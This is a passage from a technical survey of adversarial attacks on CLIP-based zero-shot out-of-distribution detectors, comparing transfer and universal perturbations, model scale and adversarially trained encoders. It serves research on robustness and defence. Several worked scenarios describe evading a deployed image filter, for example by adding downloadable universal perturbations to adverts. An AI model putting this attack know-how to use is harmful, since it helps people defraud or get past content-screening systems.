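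A stand-in for a zero-shot detector is easier to build because the detector's classifier is a list of class names run through a public text encoder. An attacker who suspects the target recognises pet breeds can list the common breeds and attack the MCM score for that list. No published transfer experiment seems to have tried this.

The first-order estimate helps explain why a large budget makes up for a poor guess at the gradient's direction. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by the full budget, following the sign of another model's gradient. If that sign is right for the target at a share p of the pixels, weighted by how strongly each affects the target's score, the attack changes the score by 2p − 1 times as much as a white-box attack with the same budget. A transferred perturbation at 16/255 then matches a white-box one at 1/255 when p is about 53%, barely above the 50% expected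 from random guessing. The linear estimate is inaccurate for changes as large as 16/255, but it suggests that transfer can work between encoders that resemble each other only weakly.

### Growing an accepted image from noise

The second attack makes an OOD image look ID, and it starts from random noise instead of a photograph. The attacker needs a single class name, such as "boxer", and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(v(x+\delta),\, t\big) - \lambda \cos\big(v(x+\delta),\, v(x)\big)$$

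where v is CLIP's image vector in the shared space and t is the text vector for "this is a photo of a boxer". The first term pulls the image towards the name. The second pushes it away from the original noise and has a weight λ of 0.25. The attack could do without the second term in principle, but Inkawhich and colleagues found that it improved transfer.

They computed 1,000 such images over 500 steps, using LAION's ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 together, and tested them on ViT-H/14 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14. AUROC again has its usual meaning here, so a low value means a strong attack.

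| Task and target | AUROC | FPR95 | Classified as the chosen name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, white-box | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-20, white-box | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pets, transferred | 79.6% | 69.4% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-20, transferred | 71.6% | 82.6% | 94.0% |

In the white-box tests, almost every noise image scored higher than almost every real photograph of a pet. The transferred noise images were less effective against the detector on ViT-L/14, which had an AUROC of 79.6% because a real pet usually scored higher than a noise image. The detector still accepted 69.4% of the transferred images, because they scored higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of pets.

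The noise images are less of a threat than you would expect from those numbers, because they don't look like photographs. They contain some visible structure, but a person would not mistake one for a boxer. The insurance fraudster could use one only if no person checks the picture.

They also provide little evidence about small perturbations. The 16/255 default belongs to the attack on ID images, and Inkawhich and colleagues state no budget for the noise images. A budget would mean little for those anyway, since they don't need to resemble an original. The builder of the pet recogniser would worry most about a photograph of a lorry that passes as a boxer on an unseen encoder after changes too small to notice. Inkawhich and colleagues left to future work whether the same method could produce one.

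### Later transfer and universal perturbations

Later papers mostly test other tasks. Pulfer and colleagues, who used almost the same push as Away From Start, found that perturbations rarely transferred between encoders, and not reliably even between two sizes of the same model. They describe Inkawhich and colleagues' attack as the only earlier one aimed at OOD rejection.

Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent contradiction. Pulfer and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 and kept the average distortion to a typical change of about 2.6 levels. They attacked from one model at a time, and the encoders they compared learned from images alone under seven different training schemes. Attacks transfer much more easily among eight CLIP models with the same training objective. Pulfer and colleagues add that their perturbations don't survive resizing or flipping,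 which would limit their use in practice.

Shared components seem to make transfer feasible. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) finds that systems for quite different tasks become vulnerable to the same perturbations when they all rely on CLIP's image encoder. However, perturbations from larger source models don't always transfer better. *VEAttack* (2025) used the image encoders of two large vision-language models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, as sources with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the perturbations had little effect on other models' captions. Further training had probably moved those encoders away from the standard CLIP models.

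The strongest recent attack on unseen CLIP encoders, from *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any image. The method optimises this pattern to minimise the same cosine similarity as Away From Start, averaged over ImageNet photographs and many source encoders, within a budget of 12/255. Using every encoder at every step would be slow, so the method picks a few each time, favouring those that the current pattern fools least and those it has rarely used.

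Huang and colleagues tested the pattern on nine CLIP-style encoders that were not among the sources. They measured success as the share of the original accuracy that the pattern destroyed. Averaged over eight classification datasets, this was 48.4% with one source encoder and 75.6% with 64 to choose from. On ImageNet it rose from 31.2% to 63.4%. The method selected vision transformers most often, including ViT-H/14 models trained on very large datasets, which is consistent with Inkawhich and colleagues' finding about the best source.

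The attack takes much less computation with a universal pattern. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of these patterns, so the seller with the banned dog could download one and add it to every advert without running an encoder. They also built targeted patterns that pull any image towards a chosen text. A pattern aimed at "a photo of a boxer" would be the natural way to test whether an image of a lorry can pass as a pet on an unseen encoder.

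They report results for classification, retrieval, captioning and question answering, but not for OOD detection. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, 2025) covers classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation, but also omits OOD detection. Silva notes that the attack that transferred best in that comparison got much of its lead from changing the text as well as the image. An attacker can't do that against a zero-shot detector, because the builder writes the class names. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of a universal perturbation on MCM or on a detector with negative labels.

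Classification results don't show how these attacks affect out-of-distribution detection. Huang and colleagues found that their patterns look like buildings to people, while CLIP encoders match them to unrelated concepts, including some related to cheese. Adding such a pattern to a photograph of a pug would probably lower the MCM score of a detector that uses a list of dog breeds, but adding it to a photograph of a lorry might raise the score of a detector that uses a list of dishes.

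## Comparisons across model size and pretraining data

Larger encoders and broader pretraining usually improve detection on unaltered photographs. It is unclear whether this gain survives an attack, because no published experiment seems to vary size or training data in a controlled way and then attack the detection score. The closest evidence comes from Inkawhich and colleagues, who report white-box attacks on six CLIP encoders. Under attack, the largest encoder rejected the most valid photographs in all four tasks, but the attack budget was too large to rank the encoders fairly. In classification tests, undefended CLIP encoders of several sizes lost all their accuracy at a quarter of that budget.

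### What "scale" covers

Papers use "scale" for the number of parameters, the number of training images and the range of concepts those images cover. Some comparisons also mix models trained on perturbed images with models that were not. The table shows how these four properties vary together across six encoders. Most of the counts come from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025).

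| Encoder | Parameters | Training images | Source of the images | Trained on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 400 million | private web collection | no |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 400 million | private web collection | no |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 2 billion | public web collection | no |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 1,136 million | 22 billion | Google's WebLI collection | no |
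| DINOv2-G | 1,140 million | 142 million | curated, no text | no |
| ΔCLIP-H/14 | about 986 million | 1.4 billion | DataComp-1B, web pairs | yes |

The first and third rows differ in parameter count, number of training images and image source. ΔCLIP, from *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), keeps 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 keeps none. ΔCLIP is also more than twice as large and was trained on more images. Size can't be the main reason for the gap, because the same paper reports 42.5% for a ViT-L/14 that started from OpenAI's weights and was then trained on perturbed ImageNet photographs.

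Parameter counts also need care when comparing models trained with and without text. Zimmerli and colleagues list a CLIP ViT-B/16 at 149.6 million parameters, while a ViT-B/16 trained without text has 86.9 million. The difference is presumably CLIP's text encoder, which does not process the image.

The range of concepts in a pretraining dataset is the hardest property to measure, because a dataset can grow without covering anything new. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared the robustness of 84 zero-shot CLIP models to changes such as pose and background. As in the earlier detection results, the trend depended on the data source, and models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend. The source is therefore a better proxy for the range of concepts than the number of images, though it also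 reflects how well the images were filtered.

### White-box results for six CLIP encoders

Inkawhich and colleagues ran Away From Start, which pushes an ID image's vector away from its original position, on each encoder with full access and a budget of 16/255. Each cell gives the share of attacked ID images that the MCM detector rejected, then the share that the encoder still classified correctly. Without an attack, the detector rejects 5% of ID images.

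| Encoder | Pets | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 85.0% (1.7%) | 76.9% (0.0%) | 94.0% (1.6%) | 51.0% (0.5%) |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 76.8% (1.2%) | 90.6% (0.0%) | 95.8% (1.0%) | 50.4% (0.4%) |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 93.5% (7.0%) | 87.8% (0.2%) | 97.2% (8.2%) | 62.7% (3.3%) |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 69.3% (1.0%) | 84.1% (0.0%) | 96.8% (0.5%) | 74.4% (0.2%) |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 96.5% (0.5%) | 96.7% (0.0%) | 97.9% (3.6%) | 80.6% (1.4%) |
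| LAION ViT-H/14 | 98.7% (0.2%) | 98.9% (0.0%) | 99.3% (2.7%) | 85.3% (1.3%) |

Among encoders from the same publisher, ViT-L/14 rejected a larger share of attacked photographs than ViT-B/32 in every task, and LAION's ViT-H/14 rejected a larger share still. On ImageNet-100, the training data mattered at least as much as model size. Replacing OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with LAION's, which has the same architecture, raised the share by 23.4 points, while replacing it with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 raised it by 11.7 points. Across the four tasks and the two shared architectures, LAION's encoder rejected more attacked photographs than OpenAI's in every comparison except ViT-B/32 on Pets.

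The accuracies in brackets rank the encoders differently. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 still classified 7.0% of the pets correctly, compared with 1.7% for its ViT-B/32, so the larger encoder held up slightly better. Among the LAION encoders, the larger two kept more accuracy on both ImageNet tasks but less on Pets. All the figures are 8.2% or lower, so these differences may reflect how well the search ran on each network more than the networks themselves.

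The rejected share is also a poor basis for a ranking, because each detector's threshold depends on its own clean scores. Suppose that, with either of two encoders, a typical clean pet image scores 0.12 higher for its best-matching breed name than for the average name. The threshold that accepts 95% of clean pets is a lead of 0.10 for encoder A and 0.06 for encoder B. An attack that lowers every lead by 0.04 leaves a typical pet at 0.08, which A rejects and B accepts. The attack lowers the scores equally for both encoders, but A looks more fragile because its clean scores are more tightly grouped, which would normally make it the better detector.

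This doesn't fully explain the ImageNet-100 results, because the detectors that reject the most real OOD photographs don't always reject the most attacked ones. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and LAION's ViT-L/14 both reject about 70% of real OOD photographs, averaged over the four usual collections, but OpenAI's model rejected 50.4% of the attacked photographs and LAION's rejected 80.6%. LAION's ViT-B/32 rejects only 57% of the real photographs but rejected 74.4% of the attacked ones. The encoders must also differ in how far the attack moves the image vector or in where the vector lands, and the published figures don't separate the two.

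The larger problem is the attack budget of 16/255, which can hide differences between encoders. An encoder that fails at 0.5/255 and one that withstands attacks up to 3/255 would both fail at 16/255, although the second tolerates six times as much perturbation. Inkawhich and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, but the only white-box target in that test was LAION's ViT-H/14, so it provides no comparison between sizes. The white-box comparison of encoders also covers only attacks that make ID images look OOD.

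### Classification accuracy at smaller budgets

Classification tests use budgets closer to Fort's 1/255 and include an encoder larger than the ViT-B models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three of OpenAI's encoders as a baseline for a defence in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*. Wang and colleagues did the same with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 by 336 resolution. Both attacks use the correct class to search for a perturbation that makes the encoder choose another one.

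| OpenAI encoder | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.5% | 0.0% | 1/255 |
| ViT-B/32 | 64.4% | 0.0% | 4/255 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.6% | 0.0% | 4/255 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0% | 4/255 |

Clean accuracy rises by 15 points from the top of the table to the bottom, but accuracy under attack doesn't change. The result for ViT-L/14 holds on all 15 datasets that Wang and colleagues tried, including CIFAR-10, where the model's clean accuracy was 94.9%. They attacked 1,000 random images per dataset. If all 1,000 attacks succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all images in that dataset would withstand the attack.

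The strength of the attack's search affects these numbers more than the choice of encoder does. On ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues found that single-step FGSM reduced average accuracy across six datasets to 11.8%, while two multi-step attacks with the same 4/255 budget each reduced it to 0.1%. In a comparison that used only FGSM, an encoder could easily look robust just because the search stalled on it. Attacks can also work without the true labels. When Liu and colleagues attacked CLIP's own predictions, accuracy fell to 2.9%. Some of the images classified correctly after the attack may be ones that CLIP originally got wrong and the attack moved to the correct label.

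The classification results show that, at 4/255, an attacker can move the image vector of nearly any photograph far enough to change the best-matching name with any of these encoders. A detector that uses the same vector has no extra protection. However, these results don't measure detection, because an attack can change the best-matching name without changing the MCM score.

There is less evidence for encoders outside the OpenAI family. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reported in 2024 that CLIP is not robust to adversarial attacks. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) includes SigLIP, an image–text model whose training judges each image–text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. On the study's own measure of evidence, encoders trained for robustness scored 3.3 to 5.0 at the larger of two reported budgets. SigLIP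 scored between 0.08 and 0.35 at every budget, about the same as an undefended CLIP. This measure isn't robust accuracy, and the study notes that SigLIP differs from the CLIP encoders in objective, scale and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. The result does make it less likely that training on a much larger web collection is enough on its own to make an encoder robust.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published curves of robust accuracy against model size at stated small perturbation budgets for the OpenCLIP family, SigLIP 2 or DINOv3.

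### A survey that does find a benefit from size

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, from a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million images to SigLIP models trained on 22 billion, and found that larger models fail less often. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified ImageNet photographs that a model gets wrong after the photographs are changed. They averaged this rate over six kinds of change: random shifts in colour and contrast, two families of geometric masks over the image, added objects, common corruptions, and artistic renditions.

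Fitting one factor at a time, they found that ten times as many training images went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But big models usually train on big collections, and in their sample the two had a correlation of 0.59. Fitting both together gave

$$\mathrm{ASR} = -0.46 \log_{10}(x_{\text{data}}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(x_{\text{model}}) + 137.67$$

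with ASR in percent. Going from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to LAION's ViT-H/14 multiplies the parameters by 6.5 and the training images by 5. On this formula, the parameters would lower the success rate by about 10 points and the images by about 0.3.

The estimated effect of model size is probably slightly off for image–text models because their parameter counts seem to include the text encoders. The formula predicts that a CLIP ViT-B/16 will fail about three points less often than a ViT-B/16 trained without text, solely because of weights that don't process images. CLIP models mostly did worse than their amount of training data would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the quality of web captions and images. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, though, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

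Unlike Fort's attacks, these "attacks" use no gradients, have no pixel budget, and make plainly visible changes. They are closer to the noise experiments on natural images and share their limitation, since no one chooses the change to defeat a particular model. Results on the two kinds of test can differ greatly, as they do for DINOv2. DINOv2-G had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, 10.3%, yet Pulfer and colleagues' small perturbations cut a public DINOv2 encoder to 0.2% accuracy. The encoder sizes may differ, but that couldn't plausibly explain such a large gap. Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

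They also cite earlier work in which larger models reached higher robust accuracy under a strong gradient attack on ImageNet, but those models had been trained on perturbed images. Size may therefore help an encoder learn stability when it is trained for it, which does not imply that size alone makes an encoder stable.

### Why broad pretraining might help

Training on a wide range of concepts could make a model more robust, because the model should rely more on what an object is and less on the quirks of one dataset. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models tend to classify objects by shape, and that this tendency weakens after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Changing each pixel by a few levels can't alter an object's shape, so the attack should be hard if the detector really depended on shape.

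The results above go against this, since CLIP's ViT-L/14 had the broad pretraining and still lost all its accuracy at 4/255. This is probably because tests of shape bias use natural or stylised images, in which shape and texture vary in ordinary ways. They show which cue a model relies on when both are present, but not whether its shape filters are robust to small patterns chosen to excite them. The 2024 benchmark also weakens the premise by suggesting that CLIP's robustness to natural shifts may come partly from overlap between the test images and the training data.

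The other reason is that larger encoders may have larger margins. If a larger encoder gives an image of a pug a higher similarity to "pug" and lower similarities to everything else, an attacker needs a larger perturbation. This must be right to some extent, since to first order, doubling the margin doubles the budget the attacker needs if the encoder's sensitivity to pixels stays fixed.

Margins can't grow enough to matter at the usual attack budgets. Fort's CLIP detector had already failed at 1/255. To withstand 8/255 with the same sensitivity, it would need margins at least eight times larger. In Jiang and colleagues' figures, the gap between matching and mismatched pairs is 0.2, so it would have to reach 1.6. Even an image that matched its class name perfectly, with a similarity of 1, would then need a similarity of −0.6 or lower with every other name. That is impossible for three or more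 classes, because three vectors can't all have pairwise cosines below −0.5. Any large gain in robustness therefore has to come from the encoder's vector moving less under attack.

### Why it might not help

CLIP's contrastive loss has no term that keeps an image's embedding stable when its pixels change slightly. If an encoder maps a training photograph to the right place in embedding space but maps a copy with pixels changed by 1/255 somewhere else, the loss does not penalize the error unless the copy is also in the training set.

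More training images don't close this gap. Even a training set of 22 billion will contain almost none of the images within 8/255 of any given image, apart from near-duplicates. Random crops, the only augmentation that Radford and colleagues used, change an image's framing but don't produce the patterns an attacker would choose.

The loss also does little to widen margins once they reach a certain size. CLIP divides similarities by a learned temperature that ended at about 0.01. If the right caption leads every other caption in a batch of 32,768 by 0.1, its softmax probability is about 40%. If it leads by 0.2, the probability is 99.99% and the loss is almost zero. Doubling the batch raises the lead needed for the same loss by only 0.007. This fits the gap of about 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report, and suggests that training a larger model on more data would mostly bring more kinds of image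 up to that gap without widening it much further. That would improve detection on natural images, as the benchmarks show, but barely change the worst case.

A larger model can be easier to attack if it also takes larger images, as the largest versions of these encoders often do. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, 2.25 times as many as one of 224 by 224. If the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues carries over to these networks, the same budget would move the output 1.5 times as far. OpenAI's 336-pixel ViT-L/14 is more accurate than the 224-pixel version on clean ImageNet photographs, 76.6% against 75.5%, but may well be easier to attack.

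The evidence favours the second argument, which predicts that undefended encoders fail at small budgets whatever their size. Every undefended encoder tested so far has done so. But the evidence doesn't rule out a modest benefit from size. If a ViT-H/14 tolerated a budget of 0.6/255 and a ViT-B/32 only 0.3/255, the experiments above would not have detected the difference, because they all start at 1/255 or higher.

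### The missing experiment

A fairly ordinary experiment could separate the effects of model size and pretraining data on adversarial vulnerability. It would use two sets of encoders, all taking 224-by-224 images. The first set would vary the architecture while keeping the training collection the same, as with LAION's ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. The second would keep the architecture the same and increase the size of the collection. Tu and colleagues' 84 models include 25 trained on subsets of a single web pool, ranging from 14 million to 1 billion images, and those that share an architecture could form the second set. Their study measured OOD detection on all 84 models, along with calibration, retrieval and 3D corruption, but its listed tests do not include bounded pixel attacks.

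Testing the effect of breadth would require a third set of models, trained on the same number of images but different ranges of concepts. Public checkpoints may not include such a set, so researchers would probably have to train one, most likely at a small scale.

The attack should optimize the detection score directly, both raising and lowering it. PGD with several random starts would be enough if the number of steps is increased until the AUROC stops falling for every encoder. For scores with a low temperature, the attack should optimize the difference score instead. Each encoder should get the same class names and prompts.

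The budgets should start well below Fort's, at perhaps 0.1/255, and rise to 4/255. Encoders may still differ at the lowest budgets, although these don't describe a practical threat. Plotting AUROC at every budget would show whether a larger encoder only starts with a higher AUROC and then fails at the same budget, or whether its whole curve is shifted toward larger budgets. FPR95 at a threshold fixed on clean photographs would show how a deployed detector would behave. Recording how far the image vector moves would also help, since this doesn't depend on the detection score.

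With 1,000 attacked images, the standard error of each AUROC would be at most about 1.6 points. The attacks would take little compute, because running 100 steps on each image, at six budgets and in two directions, requires only 1.2 million gradient computations per encoder. That is roughly one pass over the ImageNet training set, or ten passes with ten random starts.

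## Experiments with hardened encoders and test-time defences

Every undefended encoder in the published tests, regardless of size, failed at a small perturbation budget. Researchers have therefore tried to defend CLIP, either by training the image encoder on perturbed images or by processing each incoming image to counteract any perturbation. Both approaches greatly improve classification of attacked images. One retrained encoder names the right breed for 78.6% of attacked pet photographs, while undefended CLIP gets none right. But these experiments measure classification accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of how well a detector would separate in-distribution images, such as pets, from out-of-distribution ones, such as lorries.

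### Training the encoder on perturbed images

TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP all use the adversarial training approach of Mądry and colleagues, but with different losses. At each training step, PGD searches within the budget for the perturbation that makes the loss largest, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

TeCoA, from Mao and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on labelled photographs and keeps the text encoder fixed. For a photograph x of class y, the loss is

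$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\ln \frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)/\tau}}$$

where s_k(x+δ) is the similarity between the perturbed photograph and class name k. The loss is low when a perturbed pug still matches "pug" better than any other class name in the training set.

FARE, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor text. Write φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for a fixed copy of the original. The loss is

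$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_0(x)\|^2$$

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-L/14 for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Their loss would reach zero only if the fine-tuned encoder gave every perturbed copy of a photograph the same vector that the original CLIP gives the clean one.

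ΔCLIP, from Wang and colleagues, uses perturbed images throughout pretraining. It keeps CLIP's contrastive loss on image–text pairs and uses PGD to perturb the images so that they match the wrong captions. The text encoder is trained on clean data beforehand and stays fixed. Training used 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 that rose to 8/255 in the last stage.

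### Accuracy of the hardened encoders

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods at 4/255. The table gives clean accuracy, with accuracy under attack in brackets. The TeCoA and FARE encoders were also trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | CIFAR-100 | Oxford-IIIT Pet | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 74.4% (0%) | 93.6% (0%) | 79.4% (0%) | 61.4% (0%) |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 48.8% (18.0%) | 76.1% (55.2%) | 37.8% (8.5%) | 22.5% (6.5%) |
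| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 55.2% (16.3%) | 87.1% (50.8%) | 63.8% (12.7%) | 18.2% (11.1%) |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 78.1% (43.8%) | 92.1% (78.6%) | 91.7% (88.0%) | 37.8% (5.0%) |

TeCoA and FARE lose much of their clean accuracy on datasets that differ from ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone causes overfitting. Consistent with this, their TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 improved from 75.5% to 80.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet but fell from 77.9% to 50.2% on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models. ΔCLIP avoids most of this loss. However, it is also larger, takes bigger images and was trained partly at a higher perturbation budget, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of perturbing images from the start of training. None of the methods works well on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

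The training budget sets a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 correctly classified 91.1% of clean pet images, but only 27.9% under attack at 4/255. An encoder trained at 4/255 classified 87.1% of the clean images correctly and 50.7% under the same attack.

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) give the best comparison on CIFAR-100 at 1/255, the budget at which Fort's attack defeated a CLIP detector. They trained their own TeCoA and FARE encoders at the same budget on TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, accuracy fell from 57.14% to 0.29% for undefended CLIP, from 35.96% to 18.27% for TeCoA and from 46.67% to 11.67% for FARE. PGD gave similar figures. FARE therefore kept more accuracy than TeCoA on clean images but less under attack.

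Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) also tested FARE with the same training set and budget, but got a much worse result. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, they report that FARE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 2.96% under CW and 0.21% under AutoAttack, compared with 20.76% and 20.45% for TeCoA. FARE's drop between the two attacks suggests that CW and PGD overstated its robustness.

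The two FARE encoders also differ on clean images. On TinyImageNet, the one trained by Xing and colleagues scored 73.63%, against 57.64% for the original CLIP. A loss that only preserves CLIP's vectors shouldn't produce a 16-point gain, so their version may contain something beyond the published method. Schlarmann and colleagues' encoder, trained at 4/255 on the full ImageNet with more PGD steps, scored 36.5% on CIFAR-100 under a 2/255 attack, twice the budget in the other two tests. FARE's protection seems to depend heavily on how thoroughly the training searches for perturbations and on how many images it uses.

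### Why robust accuracy doesn't settle detection

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked photographs for which the correct class name has the highest similarity. An out-of-distribution detector compares a score with a threshold, so it can fail on a photograph that the classifier labels correctly.

In Ming and colleagues' test with 100 ImageNet class names, the MCM threshold of 0.011 requires the best name's similarity to exceed the average by about 0.10. Suppose an attacked photograph of a pug is more similar to "pug" than to each of the other 99 names by 0.068. The classifier labels it correctly, and at CLIP's trained temperature of about 0.01 the softmax gives "pug" a probability of 90%, so the TeCoA loss is already low. But the MCM score, computed at temperature 1, is 0.0107, which is below the threshold, so the detector rejects the photograph.

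Switching to a hardened encoder changes the clean scores too, so the detector's builder would choose a new threshold. Performance under attack then depends on how far an attack can move a score relative to the gap between ID and OOD scores. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would be perfectly stable, but its AUROC would be 50%, no better than chance.

Suppose an attack can change the best breed's lead by up to 0.10, and a pug's typical lead is 0.08 larger than a lorry's. The attack can then raise the lorry's lead above the pug's. If hardening the encoder cuts the possible change to 0.02 and the gap to 0.03, the lorry's lead stays below the pug's. But if the gap shrinks to 0.015, the attack can succeed again, even though the encoder is five times as stable.

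Hardening probably shrinks the gap, at least with TeCoA. TeCoA lowers the encoder's accuracy on car models from about 78% to 38%, so the correct model name can't score much higher than the others, and MCM relies on that difference. More accurate CLIP models are usually better at OOD detection, though Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens this correlation. In their main experiments, Schlarmann, Wang, Xing, Lu and their respective colleagues don't report AUROC or FPR95 for any OOD set, on clean or attacked images.

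Robust accuracy also does not measure how an encoder handles out-of-distribution images. Accuracy on a pet-breed dataset excludes lorries, for example, because a lorry has no correct breed. An encoder could therefore classify every pug correctly under attack and still let an attacker move a lorry's embedding closer to that of "boxer".

### What each training loss does for the detection score

Of the three losses, FARE's is the closest to what a detector needs because it penalises the distance in the stability bound. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a version of the bound for vectors that aren't scaled to length 1, in which any similarity changes by at most twice the distance between the two image vectors, divided by the length of the original vector. They state it for one image under two encoders, but it holds for any two image vectors.

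The guarantee is hard to reach in practice. In the worked example with three breeds, it rules out the attack on the lorry only if the distance stays below about 0.9% of the original vector's length. Undefended CLIP far exceeds this limit, even under random noise. Xing and colleagues' defence measures how far noise of up to 4/255 moves an image's vector, and their results imply that the noise moved almost every clean CIFAR-100 vector by at least 20% of its length. Accuracy fell by less than a point, so most of that movement must have been in directions that barely affect the vector's similarity to the class names.

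Adversarial fine-tuning cut this sensitivity to noise by orders of magnitude in their tests. But an attack moves the vector further than noise does, and FARE trains only on the perturbations that PGD finds for ImageNet photographs. A low average loss on those perturbations doesn't limit how far an attack can move the vector for any particular upload.

TeCoA's loss depends only on an image's relative similarities to the training names. For ImageNet, those names include many dog breeds and several kinds of lorry, so TeCoA teaches the encoder to keep a perturbed lorry closer to its own name than to a breed. This would help a detector that has the right lorry word among its negative labels. The loss does not directly train similarities to words outside ImageNet's list, which include most of the dictionary words that NegLabel draws on. Schlarmann and colleagues similarly attribute TeCoA's lower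 accuracy on other datasets to distortions for classes that it did not see in training.

ΔCLIP is trained on captions about every subject, so its training covers a far wider range of perturbed OOD images. But the contrastive loss scores an image of a lorry against its own caption and all the others, while MCM scores it only against the breed names.

Suppose an attacked lorry has a similarity of 0.30 with its caption, 0.26 with "boxer" and 0.20 and 0.19 with the other two breeds. At a temperature of 0.01, the caption's softmax probability among these four texts is about 98%, so the contrastive loss is nearly zero. MCM over the three breeds, at a temperature of 1, is 0.348, above the threshold of 0.345, so the detector accepts the lorry. A detector with "lorry" as a negative label would reject it if that label's similarity were also 0.30. This suggests that ΔCLIP's training should help detectors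 with negative labels more than it helps MCM, but testing this would require attacking both scores on the same encoder.

Mirzaei and Mathis, by contrast, designed their detector to withstand attacks on the detection score itself, but it has to be trained on the ID task, so it is not zero-shot.

### Attacks that pull an image towards a chosen text

Some evidence on hardened encoders comes from a task closer to the lorry problem than classification is. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's image encoder. They tried to make it output each of six chosen sentences, using 25 photographs per sentence. With the original CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded every time at 2/255. With TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255.

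The search used 10,000 iterations, and Schlarmann and colleagues found the attack much less successful with 500. Anyone testing MCM on a hardened encoder would probably need a similarly long search before trusting a good result. With perturbations of up to 16/255, Wang and colleagues' version of the attack succeeded in 26.7% of cases against TeCoA and 65.0% against FARE.

Making a language model output an exact sentence is much harder than raising one similarity by 0.05. A hardened encoder might therefore block every attack that tries to force such an output, yet still allow an attack that makes the detector accept an image of a lorry as a boxer.

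Hardening also protected well against transfer attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations at 4/255 on OpenFlamingo, another language model that uses CLIP's original image encoder, and applied them to LLaVA. They scored LLaVA's captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. On the attacked images, LLaVA scored 25.5 with the original encoder and 108.8 with FARE trained at 4/255. The FARE version scored 102.4 on the full set of clean images. An attacker who computes a perturbation on the most popular CLIP model would therefore probably have trouble fooling a pet recogniser that uses FARE. This protection would shrink once hardened encoders became popular, because Schlarmann and colleagues publish theirs and an attacker could compute perturbations on them directly.

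### Confidence under attack

Lu and colleagues found that attacks often make CLIP more certain, so a detector that rejects uncertain images may miss the attacked ones. At 1/255, AutoAttack and CW lowered CLIP's predictive uncertainty on CIFAR-10 while making its predictions wrong, and the same trend appeared on several other datasets.

The loss used in such attacks would lead us to expect this. PGD keeps perturbing the image after the wrong class scores highest, which makes the model increasingly confident in the wrong answer. If CLIP confidently calls an attacked pug a boxer, the detector accepts the image as in-distribution under the wrong breed, as happened with some of Inkawhich and colleagues' attacked photographs.

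Lu and colleagues measure uncertainty by turning each similarity into an amount of evidence for its class,

$$\alpha_k = e^{(s_k + 1)/0.07}$$

and combining the evidence for all K classes. One part of the uncertainty, which stands for a general lack of evidence, is K divided by the sum of K and all the α_k. Raising every similarity by 0.05 doubles each α_k and roughly halves this uncertainty, while MCM stays the same.

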